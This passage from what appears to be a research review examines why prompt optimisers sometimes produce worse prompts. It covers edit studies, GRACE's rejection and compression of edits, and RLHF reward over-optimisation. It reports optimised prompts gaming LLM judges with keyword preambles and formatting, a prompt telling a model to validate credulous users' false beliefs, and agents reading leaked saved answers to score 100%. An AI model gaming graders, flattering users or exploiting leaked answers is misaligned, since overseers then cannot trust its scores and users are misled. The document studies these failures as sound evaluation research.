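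The best evidence of a loss comes from a follow-up experiment on Hearsay with GPT-4o-mini. To test whether the list of recoveries and regressions helped the optimiser, the researchers ran the last two rounds five times with the list and five times without it.

| Average over five runs | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback cases that changed, per round | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Change in validation accuracy from the seed (points) | +4.8 | +2.4 |
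| Test cases recovered | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Test cases regressed | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Change in test accuracy from the seed (points) | −5.3 | −5.7 |

The list made the edits less disruptive, but test accuracy fell by similar amounts with or without it. In each group, the average validation score rose while the average test score fell. No judge was involved, and the labels apply a legal definition, so this looks like reverse optimisation without any dispute about values.

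However, all ten runs began from the same unusually bad first rewrite, which had lowered validation accuracy from 68% to 44% in the original search. In the later rounds, GPT-5 could see which validation cases each edit had fixed or broken, and it repaired the prompt enough to beat the seed on those 25 cases. The repair was incomplete on the 49 test cases, which GPT-5 could not see. The experiment shows how a search can return a worse prompt after a bad start, but it is weak evidence of how often a search starts that badly.

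Ten runs average out much of the random variation in GPT-5's rewriting, but they all use the same 49 test questions. A typical run with the list had about eight regressions and six recoveries, which is far from statistically significant on its own. At those rates, a loss of this size would pass the 5% threshold only with about 400 test questions, and the researchers had just 99 Hearsay questions for the search and the test together.

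## Studies of what optimisers change in a prompt

An optimiser may add a warning, a worked example and a new output format in one rewrite, so scores can show that the prompt got worse but not which change caused it. Two common explanations based on the prompt's text are that optimisers add rules too narrow to help with new cases and that the growing prompt distracts the target model from the task.

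In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) examined which kinds of edit accompany gains and losses in accuracy. They compared successive prompts in the logs of MIPROv2, GEPA and TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts in response to written criticism. They used five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, and 11 benchmarks in five groups: commonsense, maths, logic, multi-hop questions (which combine several facts) and sequential tasks such as joining the last letters of several words. For each pair of prompts, they recorded the change in accuracy on a fixed set of questions. The main analysis covers 2,095 pairs, all from MIPROv2.

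They described the edits in three ways. GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, including irrelevant material and "metacognition" (instructions to monitor one's own reasoning). A program counted surface features such as words, worked examples and terms like "first" and "then". A pattern search sorted newly inserted phrases into four kinds: meta-instructions ("make sure to", "do not"), chain of thought ("step by step"), clarity constraints ("briefly") and explicit steps (numbered instructions).

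Optimisers do not make these edits at random. A long prompt might be more likely to receive another warning and also less likely to improve, which would make warnings look harmful. To reduce this problem, Gong and Wen estimated the probability $e(X_i)$ that pair $i$ would contain a given edit, based on the earlier prompt's length, its number of worked examples, its room for improvement, the model, the dataset and the stage of the search. Each pair then received the weight

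$$w_i=\frac{T_i\,\bar P}{e(X_i)}+\frac{(1-T_i)(1-\bar P)}{1-e(X_i)},$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the pair contains the edit and 0 if not, and $\bar P$ is the share of all pairs that contain it. If 40% of pairs contain the edit, a pair that had an 80% chance of containing it, and does, counts as half a pair. One that had only a 20% chance counts as two. The weighting makes the pairs with and without the edit more alike in the recorded respects. The effect size is the weighted average change in accuracy with the edit minus the weighted average change without it.

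The table gives effect sizes in percentage points. Among dozens of comparisons, a few will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so † marks the four results that were still significant after correcting for this.

| Edit | Commonsense | Maths | Logic | Multi-hop | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-instruction inserted | +1.1 | −10.3† | −2.5 | −4.4 | −0.5 |
| Clarity constraint inserted | −1.1 | 0.0 | −8.3† | +1.2 | +1.1 |
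| Chain-of-thought phrase inserted | +1.1 | −4.8 | +2.6 | +3.1 | +4.5 |
| Explicit steps inserted | 0.0 | +3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| More irrelevant material (GPT-4o's rating) | +3.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −6.0† |
| More metacognition (GPT-4o's rating) | −1.9 | −2.9 | +1.9 | −1.9 | +6.2† |
| More words | −0.9 | −0.9 | +5.1 | −6.0 | +9.7 |
| More step words ("first", "then") | −0.6 | −4.4 | +4.5 | −5.1 | +7.5 |

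The largest loss occurs with meta-instructions on maths tasks, such as "Make sure to articulate the reasoning process clearly". Most of it comes from MultiArith, where the difference before weighting was −27.7 points across 64 such edits, compared with −1.9 points across only 14 edits on GSM8K. The loss from clarity constraints on logic tasks is more consistent, at 9.9 and 7.1 points on the two logic datasets. Telling a model to be brief may well stop it from writing out the working it needs.

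The evidence that complexity in general makes prompts worse is weaker. On the last-letters task, prompts that GPT-4o rated as having more irrelevant material did worse, but prompts with more words did better. Gong and Wen treat word count as a check on GPT-4o's rating, so their check does not support the rating on this task. On maths and multi-hop questions, higher ratings for task complexity or irrelevant material were associated with losses of 1.8 to 3.9 points, none clearly different from zero.

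The benefit of step-by-step edits is also uncertain. The evidence for it is the count of step words, which was not included in the correction, and inserting explicit steps made almost no difference outside maths. The patterns also predict little. Task type explained only 0.3% of the variation in gains after accounting for room for improvement, and a score built from the associations did worse than chance at predicting where optimisation would succeed on new types of task.

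### Why the logs cannot show that an edit caused a loss

Weighting can balance prompts only on variables the researchers recorded. Suppose they did not record whether a search was going well or stuck, and half of all searches were in each state. Whatever the next prompt says, it scores 2 points higher on average if the search is going well and 8 points lower if it is stuck. If optimisers add a meta-instruction in 80% of the stuck searches and 20% of the others, prompts with the new instruction change by 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 2 = −6 points on average. Prompts without it change by 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 2 = 0. The instruction would appear to lower scores by 6 points even though it has no effect.

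Gong and Wen raise this possibility, but it is more plausible for GEPA than for MIPROv2, which writes its instructions in advance instead of reacting to failures. A bigger concern for MIPROv2 is that each candidate combines an instruction with a set of worked examples, so several things can change at once. On maths, adding worked examples was associated with a gain of 32 points, three times the size of the loss associated with meta-instructions. If candidates with meta-instructions also tended to have fewer worked examples than the prompts before them, that could explain the loss. The weights account for the number of examples in the earlier prompt, but not for the change in that number.

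A direct test of an instruction's effect would add it to a random half of the prompts and change nothing else. In one small experiment along these lines, Gong and Wen added a step-by-step instruction, with a marker for the final answer, to a prompt for Qwen2-VL-7B, and correct answers on GSM8K rose from 7 to 15 out of 25. In the logs, however, chain-of-thought phrases were associated with a drop in maths scores. The optimisers' phrases were vaguer, and some matches weren't instructions, because the pattern search also matched the label "reasoning" inside worked examples. Even so, the logs would have been a poor guide to the effect of deliberately adding this instruction.

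### How one error becomes a rule

When an optimiser model has to repair a prompt after a few failures, the easiest fix is often to add a rule about those particular cases. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this process for the optimiser APO, also known as ProTeGi, on CB, a task in which the model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The optimiser model was DeepSeek-R1 and the target model was DeepSeek-V3.

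The seed prompt contained only a request for the relationship between the two texts, and scored 89.3%. APO's first rewrite contained instructions to look for negations, uncertain language and hypotheticals, and scored 94.6%. Most of this advice was general, but one rule seemed to come from a single example: a question such as "Should they spend more?" does not imply that they should.

APO then extended this prompt in two ways. One version, which scored 92.9%, told the model to treat questions like "Wasn't X agreed?" as claims that X is true, and added short examples with invented names, such as "Should Lumina inquire, we'll acknowledge Verdant is present." The other, which scored 91.1%, added distinctions, for instance that rejecting a belief is not the same as rejecting the hypothesis, and that "He didn't plan to go" does not mean he didn't go.

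The rules about questions show how such a prompt grows. A rule that suits one kind of question gives the wrong answer for another, so the optimiser adds a second rule, and the target model then has to identify the kind of question. The trace shows how rules become narrow, but the fall from 94.6% to 91.1% is only two answers out of 56. No prompt in the trace scored below the seed, and APO finished at 96.4% on this task, so this isn't a case of reverse optimisation.

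Narrow rules could still lower overall accuracy. Suppose a rule applies to 2% of cases and raises accuracy on them by 50 points, but the extra text lowers accuracy on all other cases by 1.5 points. The overall change is 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 1.5 = −0.47 points, and ten such rules would lower accuracy by nearly five points. The optimiser model is shown the failure that the rule fixes, but not the small losses on other cases. The validation score should reflect those losses on average, but with 65 validation examples a single answer changes the score by about 1.5 points, so a loss of half a point is easy to miss.

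### GRACE: rejecting and compressing edits

Shi and colleagues built an optimiser, GRACE, to keep such rules from accumulating. It gives the optimiser model three successes and three failures, with instructions to rewrite the prompt so that it fixes the errors, preserves the correct answers and avoids special cases. GRACE then tests the rewrite on the validation set and rejects it unless it scores higher than the current prompt. After five rejections in a row, the optimiser model compresses the prompt by merging repeated advice and replacing specific instructions with general ones. The search continues from the compressed prompt whatever its score. When the search ends, GRACE returns the prompt with the best validation score.

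On CB, GRACE reached 94.6% after three rewrites. It rejected two longer versions that added distinctions about conditional statements and opinions and scored 92.9% and 91.1%. Compression reduced the instructions to little more than a sentence without lowering the score, and a later rewrite reached 96.4%. These differences are again one or two answers. The paper presents the figures as validation scores, but they are probably test scores, because they correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of the 56 test examples and not out of the 65 validation examples.

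The ablations are more informative because each changes only one part of the search. On TREC, which involves sorting questions by the type of answer they need, accepting every rewrite brought quick early gains, but the score then stalled repeatedly at a lower level. Without compression, the prompt kept growing while its score stagnated. The search also stalled early when only one of the six examples was a success, and improved very slowly when five were. On five reasoning tasks, compressing the prompt after fewer or more than five rejections usually lowered the final score.

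This is better evidence of cause than the logs. It shows that filtering and compressing edits improved the search, at least on TREC. It doesn't show that length itself was the problem, because compression also gives the search a fresh starting point. Comparing compression with a rewrite that keeps the prompt the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of a new starting point.

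GRACE also outscored PromptAgent on all 11 tasks. The table gives test scores with DeepSeek-V3 as the target model. The scores are F1 for NCBI and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Test examples | Seed | APO | PromptAgent | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 200 | 65.50 | 84.00 | 88.50 | 97.00 |
| Translation errors | 140 | 65.71 | 79.29 | 77.86 | 84.29 |
| Snarks (sarcasm) | 95 | 85.26 | 90.53 | 92.63 | 94.74 |
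| Film recommendation | 140 | 78.57 | 97.14 | 92.63 | 97.14 |
| Epistemic | 400 | 92.20 | 89.75 | 95.50 | 97.50 |
| NCBI | 940 | 60.83 | 73.83 | 71.81 | 73.83 |
| Biosses | 40 | 72.50 | 67.50 | 75.00 | 85.00 |
| Med QA | 400 | 84.75 | 85.50 | 86.00 | 86.50 |
| Subj | 1,000 | 64.20 | 94.80 | 91.50 | 95.70 |
| TREC | 500 | 66.20 | 90.60 | 90.20 | 94.20 |
| CB | 56 | 89.29 | 96.43 | 94.64 | 100.00 |

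GRACE's lead over PromptAgent is hard to explain by chance on Geometry, Subj and TREC, but it is only two answers on Med QA and three on CB. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simpler prompts, because GRACE also tried at most 80 prompts while the other optimisers tried about 300, so it had fewer chances to select one that scored well by luck. Shi and colleagues also tested several of the prompts that scored best in validation for each method and reported the best test result, which makes every optimiser look better than it would in use.

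Some optimised prompts still scored below the seed. On Biosses, APO's prompt got two fewer answers right out of 40, which is very weak evidence of harm. On Epistemic, a task about what follows from someone's beliefs, APO, OPRO and EvoPrompt all ended about 2.5 points below the seed, or roughly ten answers out of 400. Narrow rules probably don't explain all three drops, because OPRO and EvoPrompt mostly rephrase the prompt and add little. The seed's score of 92.20% is also doubtful, because no whole number of correct answers out of 400 gives that percentage. It may be a misprint or come from a different set of questions. PromptAgent's 92.63% on film recommendation has the same problem.

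GRACE's own winning prompt for TREC suggests that narrow rules don't always hurt. It is far longer than the two-sentence seed and full of special cases, yet it scored 94.2%, against 66.2% for the seed. For example, it classifies web addresses as locations, and it treats "What is the fear of hell called?" as a request for a term but "What is the fear of hell?" as a request for an explanation. TREC's categories follow conventions that a model can't easily guess, and specific rules are a good way to teach them. A narrow rule is more likely to hurt when it describes a peculiarity of one example than when it describes a convention that also applies to new cases.

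Compression also does not remove everything specific to the model used in the search. On Epistemic, when prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 were moved to GPT-4.1, GRACE's scored 82.5% and PromptAgent's 84.25%, both below the seed's 87%.

### Wording, examples and values in moral classification

*ProMoral-Bench* tests the effects of similar changes on moral questions. It uses ten fixed, hand-written prompt templates, so it cannot show what an optimiser would write. In one of its datasets, ETHICS, the model judges whether a short everyday action is acceptable. In another, Scruples, the model chooses from five answers about who is at fault in a longer dilemma from a Reddit forum. For each dataset, the researchers took the best-performing model and changed one part of its most successful prompts.

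| What changed | Dataset and model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: the model plays a "typical reasonable adult" | ETHICS, GPT-4.1 | −0.8 |
| Examples with reasoning: all acceptable actions | ETHICS, GPT-4.1 | −1.1 |
| Examples with reasoning: all unacceptable actions | ETHICS, GPT-4.1 | −1.5 |
| Examples with reasoning: two of the five answers | Scruples, Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.7 |
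| Value: self-direction replaces conformity, in a prompt that reasons from principles | Scruples, Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.3 |
| Value: the same replacement, in a prompt built around values | Scruples, Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.6 |

The paper concludes that varied examples matter more than wording. The differences on ETHICS are consistent with this, but they are small and come from single runs. The largest drop follows a change to the stated value in the template that relies most on values. The paper does not test values on ETHICS or wording on Scruples, so its table cannot be used to rank examples, wording and values.

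A lower score after changing the value is also ambiguous. The Scruples labels record the judgements of a Reddit community, and a prompt that favours self-direction may lead the model to answers that differ from those judgements more often.

Wording had a mixed effect on a third dataset, which pairs each of 200 scenarios with a slightly edited version. Replacing "think step by step" with an alternative raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the originals from 97% to 98% and lowered it on the edited versions from 95% to 94%. Each change is a difference of two answers out of 200, though the paper describes the result as doubling the model's brittleness.

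Comparing whole templates gives a clearer result. The value-based template asks the model to weigh a stated value and several ethical frameworks. For all four models, it lowered accuracy on ETHICS by 0.7 to 5.3 points and raised it on Scruples by 2.3 to 7.8 points, compared with a bare request for a judgement. This is probably because most ETHICS cases are easy. The bare request already scored between 88% and 95% there, so further deliberation could correct few answers and had many more chances to introduce errors. On Scruples, the bare request scored only 35% to 55%.

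Templates that called for more elaborate deliberation often scored much lower. One that made the model criticise and revise its own answer scored 72.7% on ETHICS with Claude Sonnet 4, against 93.7% for the bare request. The researchers ran it on fewer cases, and their program may have misread some of the long answers. But a template that made the model plan before answering gave GPT-4.1 its best ETHICS score, 96%.

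### Which patterns recur

Optimisers keep adding details from past failures to prompts after such details have stopped helping. This is the clearer of two patterns that appear in more than one study. It appears in APO's trace, in GRACE's runs without compression, and in the AIME search in which domain-specific advice raised the training score but not the validation score. The details did not clearly make a prompt perform worse than its seed in any of these cases.

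General instructions to take more care can also hurt when the target model already does well. Meta-instructions accompanied losses on maths, where the starting prompts averaged 97%, and value-based deliberation lowered scores on the easy ETHICS cases. Other changes in the prompts may explain the maths losses, so this pattern is more tentative than the other one.

The only evidence linking either pattern to value-laden tasks comes from hand-written prompts. None of the three studies had an optimiser edit a prompt for such a task, so they don't show whether it would pile up narrow moral rules, or add reminders about values that lead to answers which only name those values. They also didn't test GRACE's remedy, compression, on these tasks. Compression could easily do harm on moral questions, because an exception that looks too specific may be what makes a rule acceptable. For example, cutting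 "Respect your parents' wishes unless they put you in danger" to "Respect your parents' wishes" would make it worse advice.

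## Cases in which the optimiser learned to please its judge

A judge may score certain wording higher regardless of the answer's quality, and a prompt search can turn that preference into an instruction. Suppose a judge passes 80% of explanations that contain an approved policy term and 25% of those that don't, whatever the reasoning. With the seed prompt, the target model uses such a term in 10% of its answers and scores 30.5%. One rewrite adds a seemingly harmless request for "precise language". The terms now appear in 30% of answers, the score rises to 41.5%, and the search keeps the rewrite. A later rewrite lists the terms and adds an instruction to open with one. Usage reaches 90% and the score rises to 74.5%, although the reasoning is no better.

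The optimiser model can learn to satisfy the judge's preference without detecting it. Reading the judge's comments can speed this up, since a complaint about a missing term needs little rewording to become an instruction to include it.

True quality stays the same in this example, but it falls if the favoured wording is more common in bad answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which a model produces five kinds of output. One kind is worthless but gets a proxy score of 0.9, and it already makes up half of the output. If a prompt raises its share to 92%, the average proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.87 while the average true value falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The example shows that a search can end with a prompt far worse than its seed without finding a rare exploit like the one in Gans's example. The judge only has to overrate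 something the model already does often.

### Keyword mimicry in contract review

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the best-documented real case, from several months of automatic prompt optimisation in commercial use. The work covered ten sets of test cases on contracts, legal compliance and code quality. In the compliance sets, the target model reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks a policy, quotes the offending text and explains the problem. A program compares the decision and quotation with a human reviewer's record, and a judge decides whether the explanation means the same as the reviewer's.

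That judge was too literal. In one case, the model and the reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement as a problem. The model's explanation was that the contractor could not control revenue, while the reviewer's was that the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked an expected phrase.

The optimiser then rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of words the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects, the only independent measure Wahi reports, did not change. True performance therefore lagged behind the score, but this is not reverse optimisation because precision did not fall below that of the seed prompt.

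Precision is also an incomplete check because it measures whether the model finds defects, not how well it explains them. The judge had been failing some sound explanations, so part of the rise may have corrected marks that were too low. The preamble may equally have made the explanations worse to read. To settle this, someone independent would need to rate the explanations from before and after the change.

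The two percentages are hard to compare exactly because they can't be based on the same number of cases. The compliance sets contain 9 to 19 cases each, and no single number in that range gives both 23.1% and 80.0%. The rates could be 3 out of 13 and 12 out of 15, for example. If both come from one set, they cover different selections of its cases, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 57 points.

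Wahi does not say how the mimicry was discovered. It looked the same as a real improvement on the judge's scores, and only the comparison with precision shows otherwise. According to Wahi, nothing in the history of edits had directed the optimiser to the keywords. But the component that diagnoses failures receives the judge's verdicts on failed cases, so the optimiser may have learned of the keywords from those verdicts.

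### Two cases closer to a real loss

In another incident in the same system, the optimiser deleted correct rules because of wrong labels. A program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever certain text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the policy. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labelled "compliant". The target model correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt.

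Wahi describes the result as better by the metric and objectively worse at the task. This is probably reverse optimisation on tax clauses, since a prompt without the rules should miss omissions that the earlier prompt caught. But Wahi gives no score on correctly labelled cases, so the size of the loss is unknown, and other edits may have offset it overall. The fault was in the label, which the judge applied correctly.

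The clearest loss occurred when an early version of the system optimised a judge's prompt for rating code from 1 to 5. It measured success by how close the ratings came to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, the program recorded a 3 for each missing rating, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The search selected this prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

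A constant rating can score better than an informative one if the judge is lenient. If the reference scores for three codebases are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, its average error is 1.33. Giving every codebase a 3 reduces the error to 0.67 but does not show which code is better. The selected prompt was worse than its seed because it produced no ratings. This is reverse optimisation, although the weakness was in how the program handled errors, not in a judge's preferences.

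### Six attempts to repair a judge

An obvious remedy is to improve the judge. Wahi tried this with the code-quality judge over six rounds, comparing its ratings with reference scores for 54 codebases. The table gives the reported percentages of exact matches as counts.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
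| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for code with memory leaks in server software | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for user-interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the scoring guide achieved nothing and that changing the order of the output was the only reliable improvement. A plausible explanation is that a model made to give its score first can only justify it afterwards. The GSM8K seed prompt that asked for the answer before the working had the same defect.

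The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The last round produced five more matches than the round before it and three more than the original. Even if those five were the only results that changed, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The fall in average error is stronger evidence because that measure also reflects near misses, but every figure comes from a single run.

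Most of the reference scores also came from a model. Senior engineers rated 15 of the codebases, and the other 39 were scored by a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. One judge prompt matched the engineers on 12 of their 15 codebases (80%) but matched the reference scores on only 28 of all 54 (51.9%). Wahi treats this as overfitting to the 15. If the 28 matches include the same 12, the prompt matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But a model scored those 39, so overfitting may explain only part of the gap.

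The six rounds don't test whether a better judge would have prevented the keyword mimicry, because they involved a different judge and no search ran against the improved version. Wahi's follow-up paper points out that a judge can agree better with reference labels on ordinary cases and still have a small class of exploitable errors. These errors may hardly affect its average agreement but largely determine which prompts a search selects.

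### What the deterministic checks changed

Wahi's other remedy was to take the final decision away from language models. In the resulting system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit and a third reviews it, but only a coordinating agent can apply it. Before the review, fixed rules reject any edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the target model to use files or outside tools, or breaks the required output format. The limit on instructions rises to five for a structural revision. For an edit $p$ to the current prompt $S$, the conditions are

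$$M(p)=1,\qquad T(p)=1,\qquad R(S\oplus p)\ge R(S),$$

where $M$ is 1 if the edit passes the fixed rules, $T$ is 1 if the reviewing model approves it, and $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. The reviewing model cannot overrule a rejection by the fixed rules, and the system reverses an edit if the pass rate falls.

Wahi counts 13 interventions over roughly 50 rounds of editing: six reversals after the pass rate fell, three rejected instructions to use tools, two edits with too many examples, one placeholder scoring guide and one suspicious pass on an impossible test case. Wahi treats each as a bad change that the checks stopped, which overstates the checks' effect. The automatic selection had accepted the placeholder, and a human audit caught it. The two edits had too many examples because the optimiser's instructions allowed three while the rule allowed one.

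The six reversals are better evidence. The reviewing model had approved all six edits, and one cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading an edit was evidently a poor way to predict its effect, and rerunning the prompt prevented real losses.

However, none of the fixed rules would reliably stop keyword mimicry. A preamble in vocabulary that the judge scores highly raises $R$, and it can be added in a single edit with no examples, tools or change of format. Testing the prompt on reserved cases doesn't help if the same judge marks them. Wahi's follow-up explains that new cases can reveal that a prompt has memorised old ones but can miss a shortcut that works on the judge in every case. The remaining safeguard is the reviewing model, which is itself a judge. The optimiser gets up to three attempts to satisfy it and retains its earlier objections, so Wahi acknowledges that a successful third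 attempt may only be better tailored to the reviewer.

The strongest sign of real improvement comes from 100 contract cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 reserved ones. Wahi considers the similar rises unlikely to be a coincidence, but the rise on the reserved cases amounts to only two cases, and a language model judged both groups. None of the checks intervened in that run. Wahi reports no comparison with the same searches run without the checks, so the checks' effect on the quality of the final prompts is unknown.

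Planting an impossible test case is an easy way to detect leaked answers, but it would not expose an optimised prompt that only copies the judge's vocabulary. The first such test arose from a mistake in a set of 47 contract cases, where the stored answer required the model to flag a full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed it because they had found saved answers in their working folder, and they scored 100% on the whole set. Without access to files, the score was 68.1%. The agents' cheating is not evidence about reverse optimisation, since the difference in scores came from access to files and not from a change of prompt.

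### Exploits written in plain English

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable scores to see whether the exploits would be readable in the winning prompts. They describe the results in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, which they revised in June 2026.

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint where there was one and answering correctly elsewhere.
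- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users asked about false or speculative beliefs. The reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical ones.
- In Word Chain, the model linked words through common phrases and then criticised its own chain. A judge read the criticism and was more likely to reject links whose flaws the model had admitted, so confident self-praise paid off.

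One winning prompt for the sycophancy task divided users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer". It told the model to debunk the sceptics' suspicions and validate the believers', and supplied vocabulary for each group, such as "Pareidolia" for sceptics and "Security reports" for believers. Across all three tasks, a significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation of the reward described that exploitation. Models trained by reinforcement learning to similar rates of exploitation mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

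A prompt can also cause exploitation without describing it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the exploitative instructions from winning prompts, and in a few instances it deleted the main description but left text that still caused some exploitation. This text included examples of the behaviour and indirect cues. For example, telling the model that it was designed to work with a grading script made it copy wrong answers more often from hints that looked like a grading script. A winning prompt may also omit an exploit because the target model already uses it. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-criticism even before optimisation, so the winning prompt did not need to tell it to.

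Removing the exploitative instructions generally lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced exploitation, so those instructions were harmful. But this compares a winning prompt with a cleaned version of itself, not with its seed. The winning prompt also contained useful advice, so it could still have been better than the seed.

On Hinted MMLU, the optimised prompt probably did worse than the seed if it adopted the exploit. A model that knows 80% of the answers and follows every wrong hint gets only 40% right, because it fails every question with a hint. It would do much better under the seed if it mostly ignored the hints there. This would be a clear case of reverse optimisation, though the researchers deliberately created it by rewarding wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that exploits often become visible in the prompt, but it can't show how often ordinary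 judges have such a weakness. Of the three tasks, Word Chain has the judge most like an ordinary one.

A readable exploit can still be hard to recognise. An instruction to validate the beliefs of trusting users is easy to spot, but a request for standard policy vocabulary could easily pass for good legal drafting. A person would need to know the judge's preferences to recognise that request as an exploit.

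### Stricter instructions than the user gave

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) looks for exploitation on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests with constraints that a program can check. The researchers chose requests that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts and optimised each one separately. TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" and banned words that the user had not mentioned, which the paper calls prompt hacking.

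GPT-4.1, acting as judge, flagged such behaviour in 86% of TextGrad's prompts, 37% of those from PrefPO, the paper's own optimiser, and 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts. If the judge missed no real cases and wrongly flagged 12.8% of the optimised prompts that lacked the behaviour, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO.

Whether this counts as harm is debatable. A text of exactly 65 sentences satisfies a request for at least 50, and aiming above the minimum is a sensible way to avoid falling short. None of the original prompts passed all 20 attempts when the researchers selected them, but TextGrad's prompts did so on 84.5% of the requests. Singhal and colleagues say that the extra restrictions make responses worse in ways the checks do not capture, but they did not measure this. True quality may have fallen below that of the original prompts, or users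 may only have lost some freedom of choice. When the researchers told PrefPO to change as little as possible, the judge flagged 31% of its prompts, but the share that passed all 20 attempts fell from 82.4% to 75.7%.

### How far the cases generalise

These reports are strong evidence that a search can learn to please its judge, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Wahi collected the failures while working on other things, and warns against inferring how common each type is. Dramatic cases are also more likely to be reported, since nobody has a reason to investigate a search that works.

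*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) concerns the training of a model's weights rather than prompts, but it reports runs in which nothing happened as well as one in which the model learned to exploit its judge. In that run, a small model's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95% with GPT-4o as the judge. The model had found a style of headings, bullet points and bold text that the judge accepted as correct. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct, or about 6% of all answers, contained the reference answer, so real accuracy had hardly changed. The other models and combinations of rewards that the researchers tried looked normal, so a report on this run alone would have made the problem seem much more common.

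Applying these cases to value-laden tasks is harder still. Wahi could detect keyword mimicry by comparing the judge's scores with precision in finding defects. A question about how to weigh tradition against independence has no equivalent measure, so a search could reward the right vocabulary for a long time before anyone noticed. The closest observation comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found "fake alignment" in answers that named a value without acting on it. However, OPRO's prompts still beat the plain ones after a correction for relevance.

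Learning to please the judge is also a poor explanation for the one measured loss on a value-laden task. On new dilemmas, MIPROv2's prompt scored lower than its seed on the same measure that the search had optimised. If the prompt had exploited the judge in a way that generalised, its score should have risen on those dilemmas too. The fall is more consistent with selection noise.

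## Comparison with reward over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Optimising prompts for a judge's score can fail in a way that resembles a better-studied failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices with a score. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model corresponds to the judge in a prompt search, and its score is the proxy score.

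### An experiment with a known true score

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters takes a great many ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, replaced the raters with a model. The scores from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model defined the true quality of every answer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

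They optimised the proxy score with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, and with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the weights fixed, draws n answers to each request and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

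$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ after optimisation and $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)$ its probability before. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the policy now often gives answers that it used to give rarely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

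$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The starting policy scores zero, so a negative $R$ means optimisation has made the answers worse than at the start, as in reverse optimisation. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster early gain, and a larger $\beta$ means the damage builds up sooner. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

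| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
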